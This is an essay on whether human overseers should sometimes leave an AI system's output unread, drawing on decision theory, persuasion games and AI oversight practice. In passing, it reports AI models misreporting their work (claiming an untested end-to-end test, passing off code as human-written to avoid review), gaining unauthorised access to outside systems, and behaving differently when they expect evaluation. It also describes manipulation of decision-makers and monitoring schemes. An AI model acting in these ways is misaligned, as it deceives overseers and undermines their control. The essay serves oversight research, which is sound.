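# When declining to read an AI system's output is the rational safety policy

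## What it means to leave an AI system's output unread

An overseer is a person or body responsible for judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system's conduct and deciding what it may do. Overseers usually judge a system by reading its output, which is anything it produces that someone could read, such as answers, reports, code, written reasoning or images. Sometimes they may do better to leave part of that output unread, because it could mislead them, because its content is dangerous to know, or because the prospect of a reader changes what the system writes.

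Suppose that a company uses an AI system to maintain its software, and an employee approves each change before it takes effect. Managers propose dropping the approval step. The day before she has to decide on the proposal, the employee receives a sixty-page report that the system wrote in favour of it, with test results, figures on past incidents and replies to objections she raised in earlier meetings. She knows what the report recommends and that the system would gain more freedom of action if she agreed, and she has to choose whether to open it.

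AI developers already commission similar documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's Claude models, includes a review of that assessment by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), staff gave a model named Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In the review, which took 24 minutes, the model first disclosed that it was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, then called the text candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

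The review was worth reading, but it dealt with the wording of a public document, while the sixty-page report is a request to loosen control. A frank review alone doesn't show whether the model is also frank when it has more at stake.

### Reasons to keep the report closed

The overseer may fear that the report will mislead her. Persuasion risk is the chance that reading a text will lead someone to a belief or action they would have rejected beforehand. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours that researchers can test models for, lists a close match called "leadership manipulation". In this behaviour, a model identifies key decision-makers and tailors its messages to move them toward reducing safety measures, accelerating deployment or granting wider permissions.

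A catalogue entry gives testers a behaviour to look for, but it is not evidence that the behaviour occurs. There is some evidence for simpler kinds of deception. In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts in ways that shaped later outcomes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the release document for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists among the model's shortcomings an attempt to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and a report of an end-to-end test that it had not run. Somebody caught both, but the overseer should worry more about a slant that she would not catch, which sixty pages of true but carefully chosen facts could produce.

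She may instead fear the content itself. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The report might include, as proof of the system's skill, a working method for breaking into software that thousands of other firms use. Even if the overseer's judgement were flawless, one more person would know the method, and one more inbox and backup would contain it.

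Or she may be concerned about what the system writes when it expects a reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its circumstances, and notes that this lets a model produce different outputs under evaluation and in deployment. Anthropic found a mild version in Mythos 5, which occasionally reasons about the possibility that something is grading its work. This reasoning affects some of what the model writes, such as how much it stresses that it is following instructions. The model almost never writes the reasoning down, so someone who read all its output would seldom see it; the researchers inferred it from the model's internal activity. They saw no significant effect on more serious aspects of its conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus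 4.8, likewise describes the behavioural effects as modest. The known effect is therefore mostly on presentation, although presentation is a large part of what a reader gets from a report.

These worries call for different remedies. A better-trained or more sceptical overseer lowers the risk of persuasion but does nothing about an information hazard. Expecting a reader can affect how a system writes, but the overseer cannot undo that effect by leaving a finished report unread. If she declines to read it for this reason, she does so to maintain a rule that may shape the next report. The rule works only if the system, or the process that trains it, responds to whether anyone reads its output.

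### Probability, expected utility and updating

The choice between reading and not reading depends on comparing the expected utility of each. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the worth of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects a thing to be true. Updating means changing a probability after learning something. The standard rule for updating, called conditionalization, sets the new probability of a claim equal to its old probability given what one has learned.

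Say the overseer starts with a probability of 0.8 that dropping the approval step is safe. Approving a safe change is worth 10, approving an unsafe one costs 60, and refusing is worth 0. The expected utility of approval is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4,

so on what she knows now she refuses. Approval becomes the better choice only when her probability of safety rises above 6/7, or about 0.86.

Now suppose the report contains the result of an honest test that 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe changes pass. Out of 100 changes, 80 are safe, of which 72 pass, and 20 are unsafe, of which 6 pass. If a change passes, the overseer's probability that it is safe is 72/78, or about 0.92, so she approves it. If it fails, she refuses it. Over the 100 decisions she gains 72 × 10 − 6 × 60 = 360, or 3.6 per decision, whereas an overseer who never reads gains 0. That 3.6 is the value of information, which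 is how much more she can expect to gain by deciding after learning something than by deciding now.

Suppose instead that the system chooses which tests to include and can show a pass in all 100 cases. A pass then provides no evidence. An overseer who knew this and reasoned perfectly would keep her estimate at 0.8, refuse, and lose only the time spent reading. One who took the pass at face value would raise her estimate to 0.92 and approve every time, for an average loss of 4, so she would do better not to read the report. If an overseer can't tell an honest test from selected ones and will believe either, she should read the report only when she puts the chance of an honest test above about 53 per cent, where the gain of 3.6 from an honest test and the loss of 4 from selected ones balance.

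Much of the dispute over unread output is about the difference between those two readers. An overseer is justified in leaving a slanted text unread only if she also doubts her own ability to discount the slant. In this example, a shift of 0.06 in her probability is enough to reverse the decision.

### Policies from never asking to reading without acting

An overseer can read an AI system's report in full, leave it unread, or choose something in between. A disclosure policy is a rule that sets which AI outputs a human decision-maker sees and in how much detail. The policies below are listed from the strongest, which lets the least output reach a person, to the weakest.

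- Never ask for the output. If no report exists, nobody can leak it or fall for it, and nobody learns anything from it either. The overseer in the example is too late for this one, though she can adopt it for the next proposal.

- Erase the output unread. This suits text that a system has to produce on the way to something else. Some designs for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, make deliberate use of answers that no person reads. Erasure also destroys the record, so that if the system later misbehaves, investigators have nothing to go back to.

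- Let only a machine read it. A program or a second model scans the text, and a person sees at most an alarm. If the system also expects the machine's verdict to count, it may write for the machine much as it would for a person, so this policy need not remove the effect of an expected reader.

- Read a reduced form. Reduced reading means seeing an output only in a filtered, rewritten, summarised or machine-checked form. The overseer might ask for the table of test results without the fifty pages of argument around it. A great deal then depends on who or what does the reducing.

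- Read it after forming one's own view. She writes down her decision and her reasons, and only then opens the report. If she changes her mind, she and her colleagues can see that she did and ask which page justified it. This gives no protection against dangerous content.

- Read it, but commit not to act on it. She settles the approval on other evidence and reads the report for another purpose, for instance to learn how the system argues. The commitment needs support from outside her own head, such as a colleague who holds the decision and never sees the report, since a persuaded reader can also persuade herself that the commitment no longer applies.

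Working systems often combine these. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method by which Claude assesses each of its own conversations for signs of misuse by the user. After each response, the model receives a short instruction and returns a verdict: whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, a priority score for human review, and one sentence of explanation. The model therefore reads every conversation, and human reviewers can start from the score and the explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

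The method makes sense when the user is the one under suspicion. Applied to the sixty-page report, it would have the model that wrote the report evaluate its own advocacy, so the overseer would want to use a different model.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second AI that follows a conversation and privately advises the human when the first AI may be trying to manipulate them. This arrangement does not fit on the scale, because the person still sees every word but has help resisting manipulation.

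### Declining to read and running out of time

Most AI output goes unread because there is too much of it. When Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, the wider of its searches covered about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to finish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first automated scan looked for traces such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review.

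Leaving output unread is a policy rather than a backlog if the overseer would still not read it given a free month. She should be able to state the reason for the policy and name the check that replaces reading. Someone may eventually read the text in a backlog, so a system has no grounds for writing as though nobody will. A backlog also leaves unread whatever looks unremarkable, and a deceptive text would be written to look that way.

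Sometimes output goes unread without anyone having decided that it should. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so no reviewer received any of it. When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model scan everything the humans had typed. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming set. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely that other, similar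 gaps existed.

### Where the question comes from

Several fields bear on the overseer's problem. Decision theory explains how to value information and how to update on it. Game theory adds other players and studies strategic ignorance, which means declining free information because others, or one's later self, would act differently if one had it. Philosophers and people who work on weapons risks have asked when spreading true information does harm. An older literature within AI safety covers confinement, which means running a system behind narrow, closely watched channels. Writers such as Roman Yampolskiy and Nick Bostrom considered early on that a confined system might persuade people to let it out. Experimenters measure how far machine-written text shifts opinions and whether people decide better with machine advice. These fields offer different grades of support. A theorem holds for every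 reader who meets its assumptions, but real overseers may not meet them, and the experiments study real people who are usually not overseers.

### The default of looking

Any case for leaving output unread starts at a disadvantage because people now oversee AI systems by looking at their output. European law assumes they will do so. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the requirements of the European Union's AI Act into questions for organisations that use such systems. Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it, and it is hard to reverse an output without seeing it. Article 14 also lets an overseer decide not to use the system at all in a particular situation, which leaves room for a policy of never asking the system for output.

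Developers work on the same assumption. For its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had experts inspect hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand and screened many more automatically. The work took over a hundred hours of expert time in total. According to Anthropic's account of its process for Opus 4.8, subject experts write up their findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about risk.

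The searches for internet access show that serious incidents can go undetected when output is left unchecked. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. Anthropic found no other case of similar or worse severity in the 481 million transcripts. Machines did nearly all of the searching, so the episode is strong evidence against erasing output but much weaker evidence against letting only a machine read it.

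Decision theory also supports the default, since a well-known theorem shows that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by taking in free information before deciding.

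## The theorem that free information never hurts, and where it fails

The default of looking rests on a theorem about a person who must choose among several acts and can first learn the answer to some question for free. Her expected utility is never lower if she learns the answer before choosing, and it is higher if there is any chance that the answer would make another act look better than her present choice. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and philosophers usually call the result Good's theorem.

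Good was not the first to prove the theorem. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, proved it in *Mind* in 1931, but later writers neglected her paper, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points out. Leonard Savage proved a form of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Hosiasson's result was also more general than Good's, according to *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024). She showed that if one free source is at least as informative as another, it is at least as good to consult. An ideal reader would therefore never prefer a summary of an AI system's report to the full text, if both were free to read.

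### The proof

Let *a* be any act open to the overseer and *k* any of the report's possible contents, exactly one of which she will find. P(*k*) is her present probability of finding *k*, and EU(*a* | *k*) is the expected utility of *a* after she updates on *k*.

1. Her present probability for any state of the world is the average of the probabilities she would have after each possible content, weighted by P(*k*). The same holds for the expected utility of an act, so EU(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × EU(*a* | *k*), where Σ means the sum over every *k*.

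2. If she decides now, she must choose one act for all the possible contents. The value of deciding now is the maximum of the averages, max Σ P(*k*) × EU(*a* | *k*).

3. If she reads first, she can choose a different act for each content. The value of reading first is the average of the maxima, Σ P(*k*) × max EU(*a* | *k*).

4. Call the act she would choose now *a\**. Whatever she reads, *a\** is still available, so the best act after reading is at least as good as *a\** by her new probabilities. An average of numbers that are each at least as large as their counterparts is at least as large as the average of the counterparts. The value of reading first is therefore at least the value of deciding now.

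The two values are equal only if *a\** remains a best choice whatever she finds.

Suppose an overseer thinks an AI system's proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. She can hold it back, run a limited trial or release it in full.

| | Proposal is good | Proposal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Limited trial | +1 | −1 |
| Full release | +2 | −10 |

Given what she knows now, holding and a trial are each worth 0 and full release is worth −4, so she holds. The system has also written a report on the proposal, and such reports are right two times in three. If the report is favourable, her probability that the proposal is good rises to 2/3, and a trial is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Full release is still worth only 4/3 − 10/3 = −2. If the report is unfavourable, she holds. Half of all reports are favourable, so reading first is worth 1/6, while deciding now is worth 0.

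A true report can still leave its reader worse off. Pettigrew describes someone choosing between staying in, worth 8, and going out, worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She thinks the three kinds of weather equally likely, so she would stay in. She then learns, correctly, that it is sunny or windy, and goes out. It is windy, so she gets 6 instead of 8. Good claims only that, judged before the report arrives, the expected losses from such cases never outweigh the expected gains from the others.

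### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms and later writers have drawn out several assumptions that Good's short note leaves in the background.

- Reading costs nothing and leaves the available acts and their worth as they were. Skyrms illustrates a breach with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. Dangerous content also breaches this assumption, since there the harm comes from somebody's knowing it.

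- The possible findings form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true and the reader learns which.

- The reader has one definite probability for each state and ranks acts by expected utility.

- The state of the world does not depend on what she does, including whether she looks.

- She is certain that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the act that comes out best.

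- She is deciding for herself. Good showed in a later paper, from 1974, that the argument breaks down when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing. A company that writes a disclosure policy for its overseers is in that position, so the theorem does not tell it to show them everything.

### Evidence that tilts one way

Requiring the possible answers to form a partition is stricter than requiring them to be true. In an example of Pettigrew's, a man has a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal he says "rose or teal", and if it is ochre he says "teal or ochre". His listener can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, she would decline, since the gamble is worth −1/3. Either answer is true, but it rules out one colour and leaves teal at 1/2, which makes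 the gamble look worth +1/2. She will therefore accept the gamble whichever answer he gives, and lose 1/3 on average.

Her mistake is to update only on the content of his statement and not on the fact that he made it. Someone who knew his rule would treat "teal or ochre" as proof of ochre, gamble only after the other answer, and gain 1/3 on average. An overseer likewise has to update on the fact that the system wrote a particular sentence, which requires some idea of when it would have written a different one. If the system chooses its sentences based on how it expects her to react, she faces a strategic game as well as an inference problem.

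*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes a woman who makes no such slip. She is about to enter a room and is 99 per cent sure that its wall is red sandalwood. The other two possibilities, at 0.5 per cent each, are white sandalwood under red light and red ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. If both the colour and the smell are genuine, she learns that the wall is red sandalwood, and her probability for that goes to 1. If the colour is a trick, she learns only that the wall is sandalwood. That rules out the perfumed wood, so her probability that the wall is red sandalwood still rises, to about 99.5 per cent. It rises by the same amount if the smell is the trick. She therefore knows in advance that going in will make her more confident that the wall is red sandalwood, whether or not it is.

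Suppose she has to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure payment of 0.9925. Before going in, she prefers the sure payment because she values the bet at 0.99. Afterwards, she will certainly prefer the bet. By her current valuation, she does better to choose before she goes in.

The argument depends on what counts as evidence. Das assumes that someone who sees a red wall has as evidence the fact that it is red, and not merely that it looks red. If her evidence is only that the wall looks red and that she smells sandalwood, she would have expected it in every case, so her confidence stays at 99 per cent. People who hold this second view of evidence can keep the theorem. Das is arguing against those who hold the first view and also accept conditionalization. The loss in his example is tiny, but he proves that whenever someone's way of updating is bound to raise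 her confidence in a claim, there is some decision in which she should refuse to look.

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* presents a starker case, which other philosophers devised. The hand of an unmarked clock points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance from a distance shows only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If it points at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2 open, so an even number looks twice as likely as an odd one. At every position, the wrong answer looks twice as likely as the right one, so a person who looks and then bets on odd or even always picks the wrong one.

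### Sets of probabilities and aversion to risk

The theorem also fails for people who do not hold exact probabilities. When someone's evidence doesn't support a single exact probability, some theories represent her belief by a set of probabilities. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that a person who uses such a set to make decisions may pay to avoid free evidence.

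Suppose the overseer has no idea whether some claim is true, so her set of probabilities for it runs from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses a fair coin, unrelated to the claim, and offers to tell her only whether the two agree, meaning heads with a true claim or tails with a false one. Before she hears the answer, heads has a probability of exactly 1/2, and she would take a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. If she hears that they agree, heads becomes exactly as probable as the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same range results if she hears that they disagree. If she judges bets by their worst case, either answer will make her turn down a bet she was right to want, so she would rather not hear it.

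Risk aversion can have a similar result. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give less weight to an improvement the less likely she is to get it. Ye works through a case with three states, of probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One plan yields 2, 1 and 0 in the three states, and a bolder plan yields −1, 4 and 0. Suppose she weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the square of her probability of doing at least that well. She then rates the first plan at 0.28 and the bolder one at 0.14, and chooses the first. A free test would show whether the third state holds. If it does, both plans yield 0, and if it doesn't, she will rate the bolder plan higher, at 1.22 against 1.11. Taking the test therefore amounts to choosing the bolder plan, which she currently rates lower, so she refuses the test. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have studied the same kind of refusal.

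Many decision theorists regard these results as objections to the theories rather than to the theorem, and Buchak herself considers the refusal of free information a serious drawback of her theory. The results are also of limited use to an overseer, because they would apply just as well to a weather forecast or an honest laboratory test and so give no particular reason to be wary of text from an AI system.

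### States that depend on whether one looks

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a chooser who must take either a black box or a white box, and who may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If the predictor expected the chooser to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box and can expect $1. If she looks, the weather is useless to her, but she becomes confident that the predictor expected her to look, so she takes the black box. Before looking, she values that box at 50 cents.

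An overseer is in a comparable position if her AI system behaves differently when it expects a reader, because the fact that she is reading tells her something about whether it expected one. But Schwarz's argument needs a reliable predictor. If the system can't predict whether anyone will read its output, she learns little from the fact that she is reading.

Whether the theorem holds depends partly on the decision theory. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the results one would expect on learning that one had done it. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails under this theory. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that the player would leave a visible $1,000 alone. An evidential theorist refuses a free peek into the closed box because she knows that after peeking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both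 is a sign that the closed box is empty. Skyrms argues that the theorem survives under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. Schwarz finds that argument too loose and offers the rain case, among others, against it. Pettigrew reports a newer result by Michael Nielsen that identifies the theorem with one family of causal theories. Nielsen, too, assumes that findings form a partition. Schwarz doubts that real findings ever do, since a person who learns something also learns that she has learned it.

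### Doubt about one's own updating

The failure that matters most for oversight comes from Good's assumption that the reader is certain she will update by conditionalization. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that she should not be certain of this, even if she has never made a mistake. The failure requires no predictor, no unusual theory of evidence and no departure from expected utility.

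The claim that a person will update correctly tomorrow is empirical, and a stroke tonight could make it false. Psychologists have also found many common errors in updating, such as neglecting how rare a condition is when a test comes back positive, or expecting tails because the last toss was heads. Someone who has read about these errors has reason to think she might make them too. Neth adds that a probability of zero could never change, so if she assigned zero probability to updating incorrectly, she would have to keep it at zero even after learning that she had just taken a drug that impairs her reasoning.

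His simplest example concerns Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or not bet at all. Not betting is best, and the result of the first toss shouldn't change that. But Ann gives some probability, *e*, to the possibility that seeing the first toss will make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent sure that the second will go the other way. She would then place a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Seeing the first toss cannot help her and has an expected loss of *e*/2 dollars, so she should look away, even if she would not in fact have committed the fallacy.

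Neth then proves that however small a person's doubt about her updating, there is some decision in which free information has negative value for her. The proof shows where to look for such decisions. Suppose a report should leave the overseer 67 per cent confident but might leave her 95 per cent confident. If a gamble becomes worth taking somewhere between those figures, she should refuse it but might accept it. In the earlier example, full release becomes better than holding above 10/12, or 83 per cent, which is inside the gap. If no decision threshold lies in the gap, she can be badly overconfident and still make the right choice.

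He also proves that doubts about updating can lower the value of information but never raise it. Both theorems assume that her errors are unrelated to which act is best. That assumption may be too optimistic for an AI system's report. If a system writes most persuasively when its proposal is weak, the errors occur when they do the most harm, and the loss from an error is larger than the calculation below assumes.

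Neth applies the idea to ordinary habits. Teachers mark papers without names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier grade, and investors avoid checking their shares every day because they might act on small fluctuations. He also writes that "it appears rational to refuse information designed to manipulate you", and that this can be so even if all of it is true, because you may suspect that you won't update on it rationally. His examples are social media feeds and conversation with a manipulative person. He offers self-doubt as a plausible explanation of what people do in these cases, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is the real one.

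This also changes an argument decision theorists like to use against their rivals. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether a decision theory may ever recommend paying to avoid free data. They knew of only one theory that never does, the standard Bayesian one with a single, well-behaved prior. Neth replies that the standard theory also recommends this once it drops the assumption that people are certain how they will update.

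### How much doubt is too much

Go back to the overseer with the proposal, and suppose that she is no longer sure how she will take a favourable report. With probability 1 − *e* she weighs it correctly, reaches 67 per cent and runs a trial worth 1/3. With probability *e* the writing carries her to 95 per cent. At that level of confidence full release looks worth 1.4 and a trial only 0.9, so she releases the system, which by a correct weighing is worth −2. A favourable report is therefore worth

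(1 − *e*) × 1/3 − *e* × 2,

which is positive only if *e* is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. An unfavourable report leads her to hold even if she overreacts to it, so it adds nothing on either side. The example adapts one of Neth's, in which Ann sees one toss of a coin of unknown bias and may become overconfident about the next. He puts her misplaced confidence at 90 per cent, where the modest bet and the reckless one are in fact equally attractive, which is why the figure here is 95.

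The same sum works for other numbers. Let G be what she gains, compared with not reading, when she weighs the report soundly, and let L be what she loses when it misleads her. Reading pays if (1 − *e*) × G is greater than *e* × L, which is to say if

*e* < G / (G + L).

The break-even point in the earlier decision about the approval step follows from the same rule.

The limit on *e* rises quickly as reports become more accurate. In the present example, it is 1 in 15 when reports are right 60 per cent of the time, 1 in 3 at 75 per cent, and 3 in 5 at 80 per cent. From about 83 per cent upwards, full release after a favourable report is no worse than holding, so she should read however excitable she is.

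If a bad release caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, L would be 32 and the limit on *e* would fall to about 1 per cent. But the overseer would then release the system only if she were more than 99 per cent confident it was safe, so the text would have to raise her confidence further to do any damage. The higher stakes therefore justify leaving the report unread only if she thinks the text could make her that confident.

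All of this requires an estimate of *e*, which the theorem does not supply. An overseer who only vaguely senses that AI systems are persuasive can't tell whether *e* is 2 per cent or 20 for her. Experiments with real readers can help, and so can her own record, if she writes down her view before reading each report and tracks how often a report changed her mind in a way she later regretted.

### Removing the dangerous option

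Restricting the overseer's options can also avoid the loss, even if she reads the report. Suppose her employer allows her to hold a proposal or run a trial, but not to approve full release. A favourable report that ought to raise her confidence to 67 per cent may still raise it to 95, but a trial is her best option at either level. The trial is worth 1/3 either way, so *e* drops out of the sum and reading is again worth 1/6 overall.

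The protection extends even to a reader so suggestible that she wants to go ahead after every report, favourable or not. She runs a trial every time, and with half of all proposals good she averages 0, the same as if she had read nothing. She would do worse only if she ran trials after unfavourable reports and declined after favourable ones. But if only 40 per cent of proposals were good, she would lose 0.2 on average by running a trial every time, and she would need a smaller trial or a better report.

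Skyrms finds both precautions in the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. In his telling, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless, so he arranges not to hear it, and to be unable to act on it if he does. In Homer, he leaves his ears open and relies only on being tied to the mast, so he hears the song and still gets home.

Taking the option of full release away from the reader can also lose value. If the reports were right 95 per cent of the time, full release after a favourable one would be worth 1.4 and a trial only 0.9, so removing the option would lose 0.5 on each favourable report. At 67 per cent accuracy, removing it loses nothing, because a reader who reasons soundly would never use it. An organisation can recover part of the loss by leaving the option of full release to a colleague who has not read the report.

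A plan made in advance can have a similar effect without changing her formal powers. Ye proves that more information is never worse for someone who is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before she got it. Here the plan would be to run a trial if the report is favourable and to hold if it is not. Ye points out that such a person need not trust herself to update well, and suggests some device that makes her carry out the plan without reconsidering it. Like any commitment not to act on a report, the plan needs that outside support, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to a plan one no longer thinks best.

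Planning ahead also has practical limits. In Ye's account, the reader applies the plan to what she takes the evidence to be, so it guards against giving a report too much weight but not against misunderstanding it. Planning for "favourable" and "unfavourable" is easy, but a sixty-page report may contain something nobody planned for, and that might be the very reason for reading it. Restricting the reader's powers handles surprises better, because nothing in the report can give her an option she doesn't have.

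### Objections

The most common reply is that she should read the report but discount its arguments, because she knows that the system is pushing for more freedom. That works if she discounts them by the right amount, but doing so is what correct updating consists of, and she is unsure she will manage it. Resolving to be sceptical lowers *e*, though not to zero. The reduction may be enough, and in the example the report is worth reading if practice cuts *e* from 20 per cent to 10. Discounting too much is the less harmful mistake here, because she then goes back to holding and only misses the trial. A sceptical overseer therefore has more reason to read than a trusting one, provided that she stays sceptical throughout the report.

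Someone might also object that a rational agent would trust herself, and there is a serious argument for this. Skyrms shows that if a person's present beliefs do not defer to her expected future beliefs, somebody who knows no more than she does can offer her a series of bets, some now and some later, that lose her money whatever happens. Avoiding such a loss looks like a minimum standard of rationality. Yet Ulysses also fails this test, and Skyrms calls his precautions prudent. The sure loss shows that something will go wrong if her later self is free to bet. She can respond now by restricting what her later self may do, and it would be odd to respond instead by deciding to believe that nothing is wrong. Neth separates two claims that the objection runs together. Perhaps everyone ought to conditionalize, but it does not follow that anyone should be certain of doing so, just as a runner can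 plan to finish a race without being certain that she will.

The more worrying objection is that the argument lets people ignore whatever they don't want to hear. A manager who dislikes a safety warning could declare herself easily swayed and not read it. The rule gives her less of an excuse than she might hope, because it depends on what she would do if the text misled her. If the proposal is on hold and the report is a warning, the worst that can happen is that she keeps holding, so L is zero and she should read it at any value of *e*. If the system is already running, an exaggerated warning could make her stop something useful, but that loss is usually smaller than the loss from a bad release, and she can often reverse it. The case for not reading is strongest for texts in favor of a large, irreversible step, and a manager in a hurry seldom wants to avoid those texts.

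She could still cheat by inflating *e* for reports she dislikes. Her colleagues can make that harder by asking her to write down *e*, G and L before she knows which side a report supports, and to use the same *e* for reports that support her own plans. They can also ask why she needs to leave the report unread when taking away one of her options would let her read it safely.

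## Strategic ignorance and persuasion as games

Whoever writes a report arguing for dropping an approval step may choose its contents with the overseer's reaction in mind. Good's theorem concerns evidence that nobody arranged for the reader. Game theory covers evidence that someone did arrange, and it gives two reasons for leaving a text unread. The author may use the text to exploit the reader's mistakes, or may behave worse knowing that she is willing to read.

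### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the evidence brings the probability of guilt to at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report every result.

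With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always established the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50 per cent, and she convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

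She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so her verdict is right in 70 cases. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. The investigation raises convictions from 0 to 60 but leaves her accuracy unchanged.

The judge knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation, and she updates her beliefs correctly. Correct updating requires only that her possible beliefs average out to the 30 per cent she started with, and they do, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The prosecutor can't raise the average, but he can choose how her beliefs are spread around it. He places as many cases as he can exactly at the point where she convicts, and balances them with cases in which she is sure of innocence and would have acquitted anyway.

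An AI system that picks its own tests could do the same to the overseer who decides whether to approve its changes. On the earlier figures, 80 per cent of changes are safe, and the overseer gains 10 from approving a safe change and loses 60 from approving an unsafe one. The system's best choice is a test that all safe changes and two-thirds of unsafe changes pass. She then approves about 93 of every 100 changes, 80 safe and 13.3 unsafe, when she would approve none without the test. Her net gain is 80 × 10 − 13.3 × 60 = 0.

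Good's theorem still applies to a reader who updates correctly and knows how the author chose the evidence, so she cannot lose by reading. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader gains at least as much in their set-up as in any other form of communication, so the prosecutor could not get more than 60 convictions from this judge by any other means. But a well-chosen text may give even a perfect reader no benefit, and then she has no gain to offset the loss from a mistake.

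### Readers who make mistakes

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (De Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the model to readers who update their beliefs incorrectly. One common error is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how frequent something was to begin with. Another is conservatism, moving only part of the way from the old belief to the correct new one. The table applies this approach to the same courtroom, assuming the prosecutor knows how the judge errs and picks the investigation that suits him best.

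| How the judge updates | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 60 | 70 |
| Uses the square root of the initial odds of guilt | 76 | 54 |
| Ignores the initial odds altogether | 100 | 30 |
| Moves four-fifths of the way to the correct belief | 55 | 75 |
| Moves two-sevenths of the way | 30 | 100 |
| Moves less than two-sevenths of the way | 0 | 70 |

The judge who ignores the initial odds would do far better to refuse all evidence, since a meaningless test is enough to make her convict. The moderately stubborn judge does better than the perfect one because the prosecutor has to bring stronger evidence to persuade her. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect when a firm tries to persuade a customer to buy. A bias in favour of the product makes her buy too often, while a moderate bias against it forces the firm to recommend only good matches.

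*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that a conservative reader of this kind is never worse off for reading, whatever the author does. Suppose she would refuse on what she knows now, but reading moves her part of the way towards the correct belief, and she then prefers to approve. Approval is even better at the correct belief, which lies further along the same line. Her caution can still make her miss a good option, but reading can't lead her to approve a bad one that she would have refused without it.

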